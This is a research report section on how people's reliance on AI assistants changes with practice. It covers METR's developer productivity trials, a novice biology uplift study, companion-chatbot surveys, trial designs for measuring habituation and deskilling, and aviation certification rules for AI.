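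Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

Some critics thought the developers just hadn't learned the tool yet. Although 93% had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor, the editor they used for most of their AI-assisted work. *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, a newsletter article, quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who suspected that the trial mainly measured people who were still on a steep learning curve.

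Becker and colleagues had looked for such a curve. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the rest, and speed didn't clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours with it. But the evidence is thin. Only seven of the 16 developers had used Cursor before, and the average developer completed only eight or nine tasks with AI allowed, or roughly 17 hours of work. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI, which fits Willison's explanation but could easily be chance. Becker and colleagues accept that much more experience might produce a speedup. Their data count against the kind of rapid learning drivers showed with cruise control, but don't rule out slower learning.

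The developers' mistaken belief matters more for long-term adaptation than the slowdown, which applies to early-2025 tools. In Lee and See's account, people's trust follows the performance they perceive. These developers used AI for weeks without noticing that it was slowing them down, probably because each did every task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Experience alone may therefore not correct overtrust when users never see how they would have done without the assistant.

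### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first. In February 2026 it announced that the results were unreliable and that it was changing the design. The main reason, according to METR (2026), was that more developers now declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

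| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, from the first (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new recruits (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The same ten people may have gone from losing time to saving it. Habituation could have contributed, but its effect can't be separated from the effects of better tools and of developers becoming choosier about which tasks they submitted. To isolate the effect of practice, METR would have needed first-time users working with the late-2025 tools on comparable tasks. The new recruits can't serve as this comparison group because many had been using AI all year.

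A trial underestimates the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take 10 hours unaided. AI cuts 60 of them to 9 hours and the other 40 to 5 hours, reducing the total from 1,000 hours to 740, a saving of 26%. If she withholds 30 of the 40 tasks that AI cuts to 5 hours, the remaining 70 take 700 hours unaided and 590 with AI. The measured saving is then 16%, even though every task in the trial was randomised correctly.

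METR thinks selection probably makes its estimates too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent re-analysis, examined how much selection could matter. It estimated a speedup of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour high speedups, compared with about 6% in METR's data overall. The 20% is closer to an upper estimate of the bias than to a best guess at the true speedup.

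Any long trial with an unaided control group can run into this problem, and it gets worse as the trial continues. People who have come to depend on the assistant have the most reason to refuse to work without it, and it makes the least difference to those who agree. The control group therefore becomes less representative just as the long-term effects become large enough to measure. A productivity trial will underestimate the benefit. A trial of unaided skill may also underestimate the loss, because people who suspect they can no longer do the work alone are unlikely to volunteer to be tested.

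Refusing to work without AI does not prove that someone has lost skill. METR thinks developers refused more often mainly because they now expected a bigger speedup from AI, and that its cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Earlier experiments with programmers found weaker understanding after AI-assisted learning, but METR's developers had a median of ten years' experience, and its trial didn't test what they could do unaided.

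Each of METR's proposed remedies has a drawback. More people would comply with shorter, more intensive experiments that pay more, but these would measure less adaptation. If researchers set fixed tasks, developers can't withhold the ones they dislike, but they are no longer doing their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing prevents them from choosing between tasks, but METR expects even more developers to refuse, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR also plans to use more records and questionnaires, which bring back the problem of comparing people who differed from the start.

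Employers are better placed to run such tests because they can schedule them as work. Haslbeck and colleagues were able to test randomly chosen pilots because an airline made the session part of their job. A software company could similarly assign its staff work without AI, though it would lose some output. Researchers could also recruit people before they first use an assistant, when they don't yet mind working without one, but few software developers still haven't used one.

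### Novices in a biology laboratory

Some safety decisions depend on how much a language model helps people with no training. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If people get better at using models with practice, a test on their first day of use will underestimate that risk.

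*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work in biology. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model work that could be misused. They were randomly assigned to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Earlier laboratory studies had at most ten participants or lasted a short time.

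In the group with models, 5.2% of people completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% in the other group, which is not a significant difference. Each group had about 76 people, and the interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points lower with models to 6 points higher, so the trial does not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

Because participants worked for weeks, the result already includes some practice with the tool, which makes it more informative than an afternoon's test. It doesn't cover people who had already used models for a year. How much that experience would add is unknown, but even a small gain could matter in work with several steps. Suppose a job has five independent steps, and a person succeeds at each with probability 0.57. Her chance of completing the job is 0.57^5, or 6%. If practice with the assistant raises her chance at each step by 4 points,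 about the gap that Anthropic found in chat, her chance of completing the job rises to 0.61^5, or 8.4%. A trial of 153 people would almost certainly be too small to detect this relative increase of 40%.

The gain could also be close to zero. Anthropic's gap comes from ordinary conversations and may not result from practice. Novices in a laboratory may fail because they can't recognise a bad answer or because their manual technique is poor, and more experience with a chatbot would do little to improve their technique. An evaluator could test this by giving half the assisted group several weeks of practice with the model on unrelated work before the trial. Until someone runs that test, an estimate based on newcomers needs a margin for what practised users might achieve, in addition to the margin for better models.

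### A month with a chatbot and a year with companions

When people use a chatbot for company, the outcome that matters is their own well-being. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so the trial can't show whether talking to the chatbot made people lonelier or lonely people talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. This avoided the difficulty METR had, but it meant that the trial couldn't measure the effect of using a chatbot at all.

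For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who used it most intensively at the first survey tended to still be heavy users at the second, and also used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Among the 331 who answered both surveys and were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

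Continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being, mainly through less time with other people in person. The association is small. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying these figures gives an estimated reduction in well-being, through less time with others, of about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured all three quantities in the second survey, so it's also possible that unhappy people see less of their friends and turn to chatbots as a result.

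Nearly half of the participants had used Character.AI for more than a year when the study began, and all had used it for more than a month. The study therefore describes how established users continue to use the service and can't show what changed in their first weeks.

Of the original 1,182 participants, 63% dropped out, mostly because the researchers could no longer reach them rather than because they had lost interest. About 704 were no longer active on Prolific, the site through which they had been recruited, and only about 40 of those still on the site failed to return. Even so, the people who came back had used the chatbots less intensively at the start than those who dropped out, had lower well-being, and were more likely to be single.

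Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this with a statistical correction based on how likely each person was to return. It works for differences that the first survey recorded, and otherwise depends on assumptions. For instance, if people left both Prolific and Character.AI after finding a partner or falling ill, their first answers would not show it. The researchers kept 108 people who had returned to the survey but given up chatbots, and counted their use as zero. Anthropic's usage records have no equivalent, because someone who gives up an assistant stops generating data.

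### Adapting to a model that no longer exists

Character.AI may have changed its models, its rules or the design of the service during the year between the two surveys. Zhang and colleagues had no access to information about such changes, so they couldn't tell whether users had changed or the chatbot had.

Most long studies of language models will have the same difficulty, because the models and the way people use them change so quickly. The developers in METR's first trial mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the first half of 2025. By the second trial, many open-source developers were using agents that worked on their own, and some ran several at once, which made it hard to record how long a task took. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 three months later. By contrast, the Boeing 757 pilots whom Wiener followed could spend years getting to know one flight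 computer.

When models are replaced often, users' understanding can keep falling behind. Suppose a user needs two months to learn when a model fails, and the supplier replaces it every three months with one that fails differently. She understands the current model for one month in three if nothing she has learned carries over, and for two months in three if half carries over and she needs only one month to learn the rest. Repeated-exposure studies could measure how much carries over by testing how well users predict the assistant's mistakes just before and just after an update.

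Users' reliance seems to change more smoothly than the models do. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were gradually building trust and attempting more ambitious work, while the product also improved. This measure reflects only the longest turns, about one in a thousand, and it fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was growing rapidly. But if reliance does build up across releases, users bring to each new model the trust they developed with earlier ones. That is harmless if the new model is better at everything, but if it is better on average and worse at something a user has stopped checking, she has no reason to start checking it again.

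Product changes can also make usage records hard to compare over time. Since Anthropic changed the default in August 2026, a new user who works without approving each action may never have chosen to work that way, so the approval rate no longer measures trust as it did. Comparing users before and after that date would mix the effects of their adaptation with those of the company's decision.

How well a finding applies to the next model depends on what people have adapted to. Knowledge of where a particular version goes wrong may be out of date within months. The habit of approving requests without reading them depends more on how often requests appear and how rarely anything goes wrong, so it could well persist through several generations of models.

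## Trial designs that measure change with exposure

Most studies of long-term use compare people's later results with their earlier ones, but other things change in the meantime, such as the software, the training or the season. METR's second trial, for example, could not separate the effect of practice from that of better tools. A trial can separate them if researchers decide in advance when each person starts using the assistant, so that there are always some first-time users to compare with practised ones.

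*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes a trial built on this idea. Its main example is a doctor who sees an algorithm's recommendation and then makes the decision herself. The same design works for conventional automation and machine-learned AI.

### How 274 trials handled repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi first reviewed randomised trials of algorithm assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. They found 274 trials in 246 papers. In all of them, participants used the assistant more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lasted after people no longer had it.

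The typical trial was also short, with a median of 28 decisions per person. The median number of people was 89. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases instead of real work.

The count of 51 is approximate. Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, searched for and screened the papers, and Wang then checked the data it extracted from the accepted ones. She corrected its answer on repeated use 36 times, 22 of them from "no" to "yes". If she had missed another 22 wrong "no" answers, the share would rise to 27%, so most trials would still not have addressed the issue.

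### Four groups and four effects

Suppose researchers look at everyone's t-th decision in a trial and compare four groups. Each letter stands for a group's average result, such as its share of correct decisions:

- A(t): people who have had the assistant for every decision so far, including this one
- N(t): people who have never had it
- F(t): people who have it for the first time at this decision
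- W(t): people who had it for every earlier decision and have just lost it

The four effects are differences between these averages.

| Effect | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Global | G(t) = A(t) − N(t) | Always having the assistant with never having it |
| Immediate | I(t) = F(t) − N(t) | First-time use with no use |
| Habituation | H(t) = A(t) − F(t) | Practised use with first-time use |
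| Skilling | S(t) = W(t) − N(t) | Unaided work after long use with unaided work by people who never had it |

The global effect equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because F(t) cancels out:

I(t) + H(t) = (F(t) − N(t)) + (A(t) − F(t)) = A(t) − N(t) = G(t)

The skilling effect is not part of this sum because it compares people who are all working unaided. The Polish colonoscopy study had no group that never used AI, so it could only compare doctors' results with their own earlier ones.

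All four effects compare people at the same moment, which removes the influence of anything that changes for everyone. Suppose an assistant raises accuracy by 10 points in January but by only 4 points in June. The users may have become careless, or the cases may have changed so that the assistant now helps less. At the first decision nobody is habituated, so H(1) is zero and

G(t) − G(1) = (I(t) − I(1)) + H(t)

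If people who first receive the assistant in June gain 9 points, then 1 point of the 6-point decline comes from the change in cases and 5 come from habituation. Without those new users, the whole decline might look like habituation.

### Effects with opposite signs

The immediate and habituation effects can pull in opposite directions, and a trial that reports only the global effect will not reveal this.

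| Immediate | Habituation | Global | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | + | The assistant helps at first, and less with use |
| + | − | − | Early benefit turns into harm |
| − | + | + | Early harm turns into benefit |
| − | + | − | The assistant harms at first, and less with use |

Evaluators relying on a single-visit trial would favour the assistant in the second row and reject the one in the third, although practised users would be better off with the opposite choices.

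When first-time users do worse and practised users do better, Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic training before people use the assistant on actual cases, or an interface that is easier to learn. The opposite pattern is harder to interpret because users may have started to accept everything the assistant recommends, or may have become annoyed with it and begun ignoring good advice. Telling them to trust it less would help in the first case but make matters worse in the second. The effects have the same signs in both cases, so Wang and Baiocchi also suggest interviewing users. Recording how often people follow the advice would help too.

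### Randomising people

The simplest design gives the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the participants for the whole trial and withholds it from the rest. Of the 274 trials, 124 randomised individuals this way. Every participant contributes to the estimate of the global effect throughout the trial. Wang and Baiocchi therefore consider this design more efficient for estimating that effect alone than their own, which spreads participants over more groups.

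After the first decision, though, the trial has no first-time users. If the assisted group improves more than the unaided group, researchers can't tell whether its members learned to use the assistant or the later cases happened to suit the assistant. The trial also can't measure the skilling effect, because everyone who starts with the assistant keeps it throughout.

Another 65 trials used a crossover, in which participants get both conditions in a random order. In a simple version, half the participants start with the assistant and the other half without it, and they swap midway. Just after the swap, the trial is comparing people who have just received the assistant with people who have just lost it. In the notation above, the difference is

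F(t) − W(t) = I(t) − S(t)

If the assistant immediately improves accuracy by 8 points and earlier use has lowered unaided accuracy by 6, the comparison shows a benefit of 14 points, so the deskilling makes the assistant look better.

### Randomising each decision

A third approach is to randomise whether the person gets the assistant for each decision. Fifty-two of the reviewed trials did this, and METR's first trial assigned tasks to its developers in much the same way. Because each person works both with and without the assistant, differences in ability between people largely cancel out, so researchers need fewer participants. The median number of participants was about 28 in trials that randomised decisions and 100 in trials that randomised people.

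Randomizing by patient gives every doctor a mix of assisted and unaided practice. Suppose a doctor has the assistant for a random half of her patients. By her hundredth patient she has used it about 50 times, so her assisted decisions reflect half the practice she would have had if she had used it for every patient. Those 50 uses may also have changed how she works alone, so her unaided decisions don't reliably show how a doctor without AI would decide.

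Wang and Baiocchi prove that the usual estimate of the global effect is wrong whenever results steadily improve or steadily worsen with each use. If results improve, a doctor who has the assistant for only some decisions makes worse assisted decisions than one who always has it, because they have had less practice, and better unaided decisions than one who never had it. Both errors make the assistant look less useful than it is. If practice improves assisted work but weakens unaided work, the errors have opposite signs and may partly cancel, so an estimate could be roughly right by accident.

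### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose the stepped double wedge, which extends a design by Basse, Ding and Toulis in which people start treatment at different times. The new version adds people who stop at different times and groups who always or never have the assistant.

The table shows a possible schedule for 200 pilots and five periods. The group sizes follow Wang and Baiocchi's formula, which minimizes the worst-case total squared error of the four estimates.

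| Group | Periods with the assistant | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 30 |
| Always | 1 to 5 | 25 |
| Start in period 2 | 2 to 5 | 19 |
| Start in period 3 | 3 to 5 | 20 |
| Start in period 4 | 4 and 5 | 21 |
| Start in period 5 | 5 | 24 |
| Stop before period 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Stop before period 3 | 1 and 2 | 14 |
| Stop before period 4 | 1 to 3 | 15 |
| Stop before period 5 | 1 to 4 | 18 |

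The "never" group is the largest because three of the four effects use unexposed people for comparison.

In period 4, the researchers would sort the pilots as follows:

1. The practised users are the 25 who always have the assistant and the 18 who will lose it before period 5, a total of 43.
2. The unexposed pilots are the 30 who never get it and the 24 who will start in period 5, a total of 54.
3. The first-time users are the 21 who start in period 4.
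4. The pilots who have just lost the assistant are the 15 who stopped before period 4.

Subtracting these groups' average results gives all four effects for that period. The remaining 67 pilots started or stopped earlier and don't enter any of the four estimates, but the results of those who stopped earlier show whether a drop after withdrawal lasts or disappears within a period.

The arithmetic assumes one decision per person in each period. If a period lasts a month, people who start during it are first-time users only on their first day, so the monthly average mixes the immediate effect with early habituation. Researchers could reduce this problem by scoring each person's first few decisions separately.

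For hospitals, Wang and Baiocchi suggest storing each doctor's schedule under her staff number, with a counter that advances with each patient. The software should also generate a recommendation even when it doesn't display it. Researchers then know what the assistant would have advised, and can compare how assisted and unaided people perform on the cases it gets wrong.

### An example with 58, 66 and 82% accuracy

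Wang and Baiocchi calculate how large the error from randomising decisions would be if people adapted in particular ways. In their model of automation bias, the more people have used the assistant, the more often they follow it, whether or not it is right. The following example puts invented numbers into that model.

An assistant recommends one of two options and is right 90% of the time. Without seeing the recommendation, people choose the same option in 60% of cases. With the assistant, the probability that they agree is

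q = 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 × h

where h measures habit and runs from 0 at first use to 1 for a fully habituated user. People therefore agree 70% of the time at first and 90% in the end.

They make a correct decision if they follow correct advice or reject wrong advice:

accuracy = 0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q)

With q at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, this gives 58%, 66% and 82%. The immediate effect is 8 percentage points, the habituation effect 16 and the global effect 24. The model assumes no skilling effect.

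Suppose researchers randomly provide the assistant for half of each person's decisions. In a long trial, habit settles at about 0.5 instead of 1. People then agree with 80% of the recommendations they see, and their assisted accuracy is 74%. Their unaided accuracy is still 58%, so the trial estimates a gain of 16 points, but people who always had the assistant would gain 24.

For a long trial, the general formula for this error is

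bias = −(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × β

where p is the share of decisions made with the assistant, μ is how often the assistant is right, and β is how much the habit eventually raises agreement. Here the bias is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or −8 points. Recruiting more people does not reduce it. Providing the assistant for 90% of decisions would cut it to 1.6 points, but would leave few unaided decisions for comparison.

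### Accuracy on the cases the assistant gets wrong

In this example, the assistant is right in 900 of every 1,000 decisions and wrong in 100. As first-time users become habituated, their accuracy rises from 66% to 82%, but the share of the assistant's wrong recommendations they reject falls from 30% to 10%.

| Errors per 1,000 decisions | Unaided | First use | Habituated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the assistant is right | 360 | 270 | 90 |
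| Cases where it is wrong | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Total | 420 | 340 | 180 |

Habituated users make fewer than half as many errors overall as unaided people, but 50% more in the cases where the assistant is wrong. If an error in those cases does more than nine times as much damage as an error elsewhere, habituated users do more harm in total than unaided people. That could happen if the assistant tends to fail in unusual and dangerous situations.

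The trial that randomises decisions would also give false reassurance here, because its participants are only half habituated. They would reject 20% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 10% for full-time users.

Average accuracy can also hide the difference between good and bad habits. Wang and Baiocchi describe two other models. In calibrated reliance, people learn to follow the assistant more when it is right and less when it is wrong. In alert fatigue, they follow it less after seeing its mistakes. The table uses the same starting values for all three models, with a strength of 0.2 in either direction.

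| How users adapt | Long-run accuracy | Wrong advice rejected | True global effect | Estimate from randomising half the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 82% | 10% | 24 points | 16 points |
| Calibrated reliance | 86% | 50% | 28 points | 18 points |
| Alert fatigue | 64.4% | 32% | 6.4 points | 7.2 points |

The first two groups differ by only 4 points in accuracy, but the calibrated users catch five times as many of the assistant's errors. An evaluator who scores only overall accuracy could easily miss this. A safety trial should therefore report results separately for cases where the assistant is wrong, and show how those results change with practice.

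The model of automation bias exaggerates the danger in one respect, because its users are as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice. Real people sometimes notice that a recommendation makes no sense. The separate score would measure how often they notice and whether they continue to.

A reliable assistant rarely makes enough wrong recommendations to score. If it makes one error per 1,000 decisions, a trial in which 89 people each make 28 assisted decisions would contain only two or three errors. Researchers can insert more, but these may make users more careful than they would be at work. Inserting them near the end would limit this effect, since users would already be used to the normal error rate.

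### The price in participants

The double wedge spreads its participants over many groups, and fewer of them contribute to the estimate of the global effect as the trial goes on. In the schedule for 200 pilots, 167 contribute in period 2 but only 55 in period 5. A trial in which each pilot either always or never had the assistant would use all 200 in every period.

The habituation estimate in period 5 compares 25 practised users with 24 first-time users. If their true accuracies are 82% and 66%, and each user makes one scored decision, the 95% interval extends about 24 points either side of the estimate, more than the true difference of 16 points. Averaging over periods or scoring several decisions per user would narrow the interval, though decisions by the same person are not independent.

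Wang and Baiocchi simulated the double wedge and randomising decisions. They compared the two designs' typical error in the global effect, averaged over the trial, counting both bias and random variation. The table shows roughly how many participants the double wedge needed before its error was smaller. Strength is the coefficient that sets how much past exposure changes agreement, which was 0.2 in the example above.

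| How users adapt | Strength 0.05 | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 3,678 | 833 | 175 |
| Calibrated reliance | 1,247 | 260 | Better at every size simulated |
| Alert fatigue | Not reached | Not reached | 5,827 |

The thresholds for alert fatigue are so high because the habit in that model grows only when the assistant makes a mistake. People therefore change little, and there is little bias to remove.

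Most existing trials are too small to meet these thresholds. Their median size is 89 people, and many would estimate the global effect more accurately with the biased design, because its bias would be smaller than the random error of the double wedge. Longer trials favor the double wedge because people have more time to adapt. It became the more accurate design at about 19 decisions per person when automation bias had a strength of 0.1, and at about four when the strength was 0.2.

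These thresholds apply only to the global effect. A researcher who wants to measure only that effect can assign people to always or never have the assistant, which avoids the bias and needs fewer participants than the double wedge. The double wedge is worth the extra participants when the researcher also wants to measure the other three effects, because randomising decisions can't measure those without strong assumptions about how people adapt.

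### Judges who see a score on half their cases

Imai and colleagues tested a risk score with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who was deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They gave the judge the score for even-numbered cases and withheld it for odd-numbered ones. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge who sees the score for only half of her cases may respond to it differently from one who always sees it. For example, she might ignore it altogether to be consistent across cases.

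Raji and Liu model three ways experience could change a judge's responsiveness, meaning how likely she is to follow a recommendation she would otherwise have disagreed with. Her responsiveness may rise with the share of cases that come with a score, fall as more defendants are flagged as high-risk because she can act on only a limited number, or fall as she sees errors in the scores.

The paper compares two ways of running a trial with two otherwise identical judges: either both see the score for half their cases, or one sees it for every case and the other for none. Suppose a judge's responsiveness to the score is 0.3 plus 0.4 times the share of cases with a score, and following the score every time would raise the detention rate by 20 points. With scores on half the cases, responsiveness is 0.5 and the estimated effect is 10 points. With scores on every case, responsiveness is 0.7 and the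 effect is 14 points. A trial that shows the score on only some cases therefore underestimates the effect of showing it on all of them.

If judges have limited capacity, the trial instead overestimates the effect, because a judge who sees half as many high-risk flags can respond to a larger share of them.

Imai and colleagues tested whether the score in one case influenced the judge's later decisions and found no significant sign that it did. Their test reshuffled which cases had scores while keeping the overall share the same. Raji and Liu point out that after enough cases, the judge has seen the score in about half of them, whatever the order. So the test can detect an influence that depends on the order of cases, but not one that depends on the overall share.

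Raji and Liu also ran simulations with the Wisconsin data. Changing how the score was distributed among simulated judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to tenfold for non-white women but very little for white men. Because the model generated the decisions, these results show how much the design could matter if judges behave as the model assumes, but not whether real judges do.

Comparing a judge who sees the score with one who doesn't works only if the two are otherwise alike. Judges differ a great deal, so a trial that randomised them would need many judges to avoid mistaking one judge's severity for an effect of the score.

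### Google's method for measuring user learning

Internet companies faced this problem earlier and had far more users to study. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), a paper from Google, describes two ways to find out whether people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore advertisements.

Both start from an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users see a new version of a page and others see the old one. Running the test for longer was not enough to measure the effect of users' learning, because the direct effect of the new version also changed with the season and with other updates to the system. Even small changes in the direct effect could hide the slower effect of learning, and the researchers found it practically impossible to correct for them with a statistical model.

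The first solution was to add a final period in which both groups see the same version. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from what users experienced earlier. In a trial of an assistant, this period would measure the skilling effect if nobody had the assistant, and the habituation effect if everybody did.

That method gives no result until the trial ends, which may take months. The second solution adds another group that sees the new version, whose members are redrawn at random each day from a large pool of people who normally see the old one. On any day, researchers can compare people who have had the new version for months with people who are seeing it almost for the first time. The difference is the habituation effect, which researchers can track as it develops.

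Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the advertising system in this way, typically for about three months each. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten. Because of these results, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about half over two years. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of automation bias, habit follows the same kind of exponential curve.

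The paper *Focus on the Long-Term* describes a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. The researchers needed completed long-term studies to build it.

A company with millions of users could apply the method to an AI assistant, for example to learn whether a new approval screen makes people less careful over time. The daily group works well for a change that people can use without training. It would be of little use for a cockpit assistant that requires a course, and few pilots would accept a system that appeared for one day at random.

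Clicks are also much easier to record than correct decisions. For an assistant, someone would have to check a sample of users' work, including work by people who had stopped using the assistant. Google identified users by cookies, small browser files that people can delete, so the groups might have come to differ in which users remained. Hohnhold and colleagues do not think this explains their results, partly because the quality of the advertisements reliably predicted how users changed.

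### Updated assistants and talking colleagues

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the assistant stays the same throughout the trial. If the supplier updates it halfway, comparing practised and first-time users in a later period is still fair, because both groups use the same version. But the difference between them then measures how practice with the old version affects use of the new one. Keeping one version throughout would give a clearer result, but possibly for a version that nobody uses by the time the trial ends. An assistant that adapts to each user is even harder to study, because the person and the system change together.

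Their models also assume that the assistant makes a single recommendation and the person makes a discrete choice. A language model may instead write three pages to answer a question the user worded herself, and she may keep half of what it wrote. Researchers could still compare the quality of the finished work across the four groups, but "agreeing with the assistant" would no longer have a clear meaning, and neither the models nor the formula for bias would apply directly.

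The design also assumes that participants don't influence one another, which is unrealistic in a squadron or a hospital ward. The F-16 pilots learned about the ground-avoidance system from colleagues' stories, and a pilot in the "never" group might hear enough that she was no longer a true beginner when she finally tried it. Doctors can also affect each other by competing for intensive-care beds that the assistant recommends. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning everyone at a site to the same schedule. A trial with five periods has ten schedules, so it would need at least ten hospitals, and many more for precise estimates.

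Participants who lose the assistant may be the most likely to drop out, since many of METR's developers refused to work without AI. Participants should not know their schedule in advance, because someone who expects to lose the assistant next month might start practising without it.

Finally, the design measures effects only for as long as the trial lasts. Suppose two groups adapt as in the automation-bias example, and both will eventually reach 82% accuracy. In one group, each use closes 10% of the remaining gap between current and full habit; in the other, it closes 1%. By the 28th consecutive use, the fast group is at 81% accuracy and rejects 11% of the assistant's wrong advice, while the slow group is at 70% and still rejects 25%. The slow group would need about 277 uses to come within one percentage point of its final accuracy.

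## Approval rules and monitoring in service

Companies have little reason to pay for a long trial unless a regulator requires one. Aircraft manufacturers have to show that trained crews can use new equipment safely before an airline flies with it. The rules contain much less about how crews will use it a year later.

### Flight-deck equipment and its crews

Section 25.1302 of the design rules for large aeroplanes, in both the United States and Europe, covers equipment that pilots operate from their seats, including both conventional automation and machine-learned AI. The US text as of August 2026, eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires manufacturers to show that qualified crews trained in the equipment can safely perform every task it is meant for. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help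 them manage errors of the kinds "that can be reasonably expected in service". The European rule, on the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's page *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, is almost the same.

The rule's wording on errors in service could cover long-term adaptation. Given the research on complacency, a manufacturer can reasonably expect a pilot to check fewer recommendations on her two-hundredth flight than on her first. But the rule doesn't specify how much experience with the equipment to assume, and its requirement on errors excludes skill-related errors in flying by hand. So a manufacturer doesn't have to show that its equipment helps crews manage the hand-flying mistakes they make because they are out of practice.

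Training and licensing rules deal with manual skill instead. EASA's guidance treats design, training and procedures as complementary, and warns against accepting a poor design on the grounds that training will make up for it. The design rules and the training rules might both fail to cover the opposite case, in which a good design gradually weakens pilots' skills.

The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) explains how a company can demonstrate compliance, using methods that range from a written comparison with an already approved system to simulator sessions and flight tests. The company and the FAA agree case by case on who takes part, how much training they need first and which scenarios they face. Scrutiny should be closer the more novel, complex and interconnected the equipment is.

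The company may assume that the crew has been trained and checked on the equipment. This is sensible for finding design faults, because an untrained pilot may be confused for reasons unrelated to the design. But a pilot fresh from training is only starting to adapt to the equipment. EASA's 2007 guidance on evaluations and tests sets no minimum number of sessions and does not require pilots from ordinary airline service. EASA has since proposed changes to this part of the rules in its *Regular update of CS-25*.

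The 2007 guidance does cover one kind of adaptation. It advises against adding too many protections against an error, because crews who find them a nuisance in daily operation may invent ways around them. F-16 pilots had done much the same when they switched off their early ground warnings. A one-day evaluation would probably miss this problem, because a protection that is mildly annoying at first may become intolerable after a hundred flights.

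Section 25.1302 doesn't require data from aircraft in service, but other aviation rules do. Manufacturers must report failures and defects, and European airlines must report safety occurrences and analyse flight recordings from their larger aircraft. These data show what went wrong and how the aircraft moved, but they rarely show whether a pilot checked a recommendation before accepting it.

### Proposed European rules for AI

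EASA is also preparing rules specifically for AI. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, classifies systems by the role they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person with information or decisions. Level 2 systems cooperate with a person and can decide or act under human oversight, an arrangement called human-AI teaming. Level 3 systems can operate with little or no human intervention.

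EASA published guidance on Level 2 in March 2024 and proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, so the specifications were not yet binding. EASA (2026) also extended its draft guidance to Level 3 and took comments on it until 12 August.

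In its September paper, EASA warns that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how companies will detect degraded performance, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

Most of these questions about service concern the AI rather than its users. A company could check its model every day for declining accuracy and never find out that pilots had stopped checking the model's recommendations. The questions may cover this problem if EASA counts reduced checking as misuse.

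Two details in EASA's presentations are closer to long-term adaptation. EASA moved over-reliance from the ethics part of its framework to the human factors part, where a company would have to treat it as a performance issue. EASA also proposed that Level 2 systems should carry no risk of creating attachment or encouraging addictive behaviour. Attachment usually takes repeated use to develop, so a single-visit trial could hardly test for it, and no trial can show that a risk is zero.

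### A review method from HAIKU

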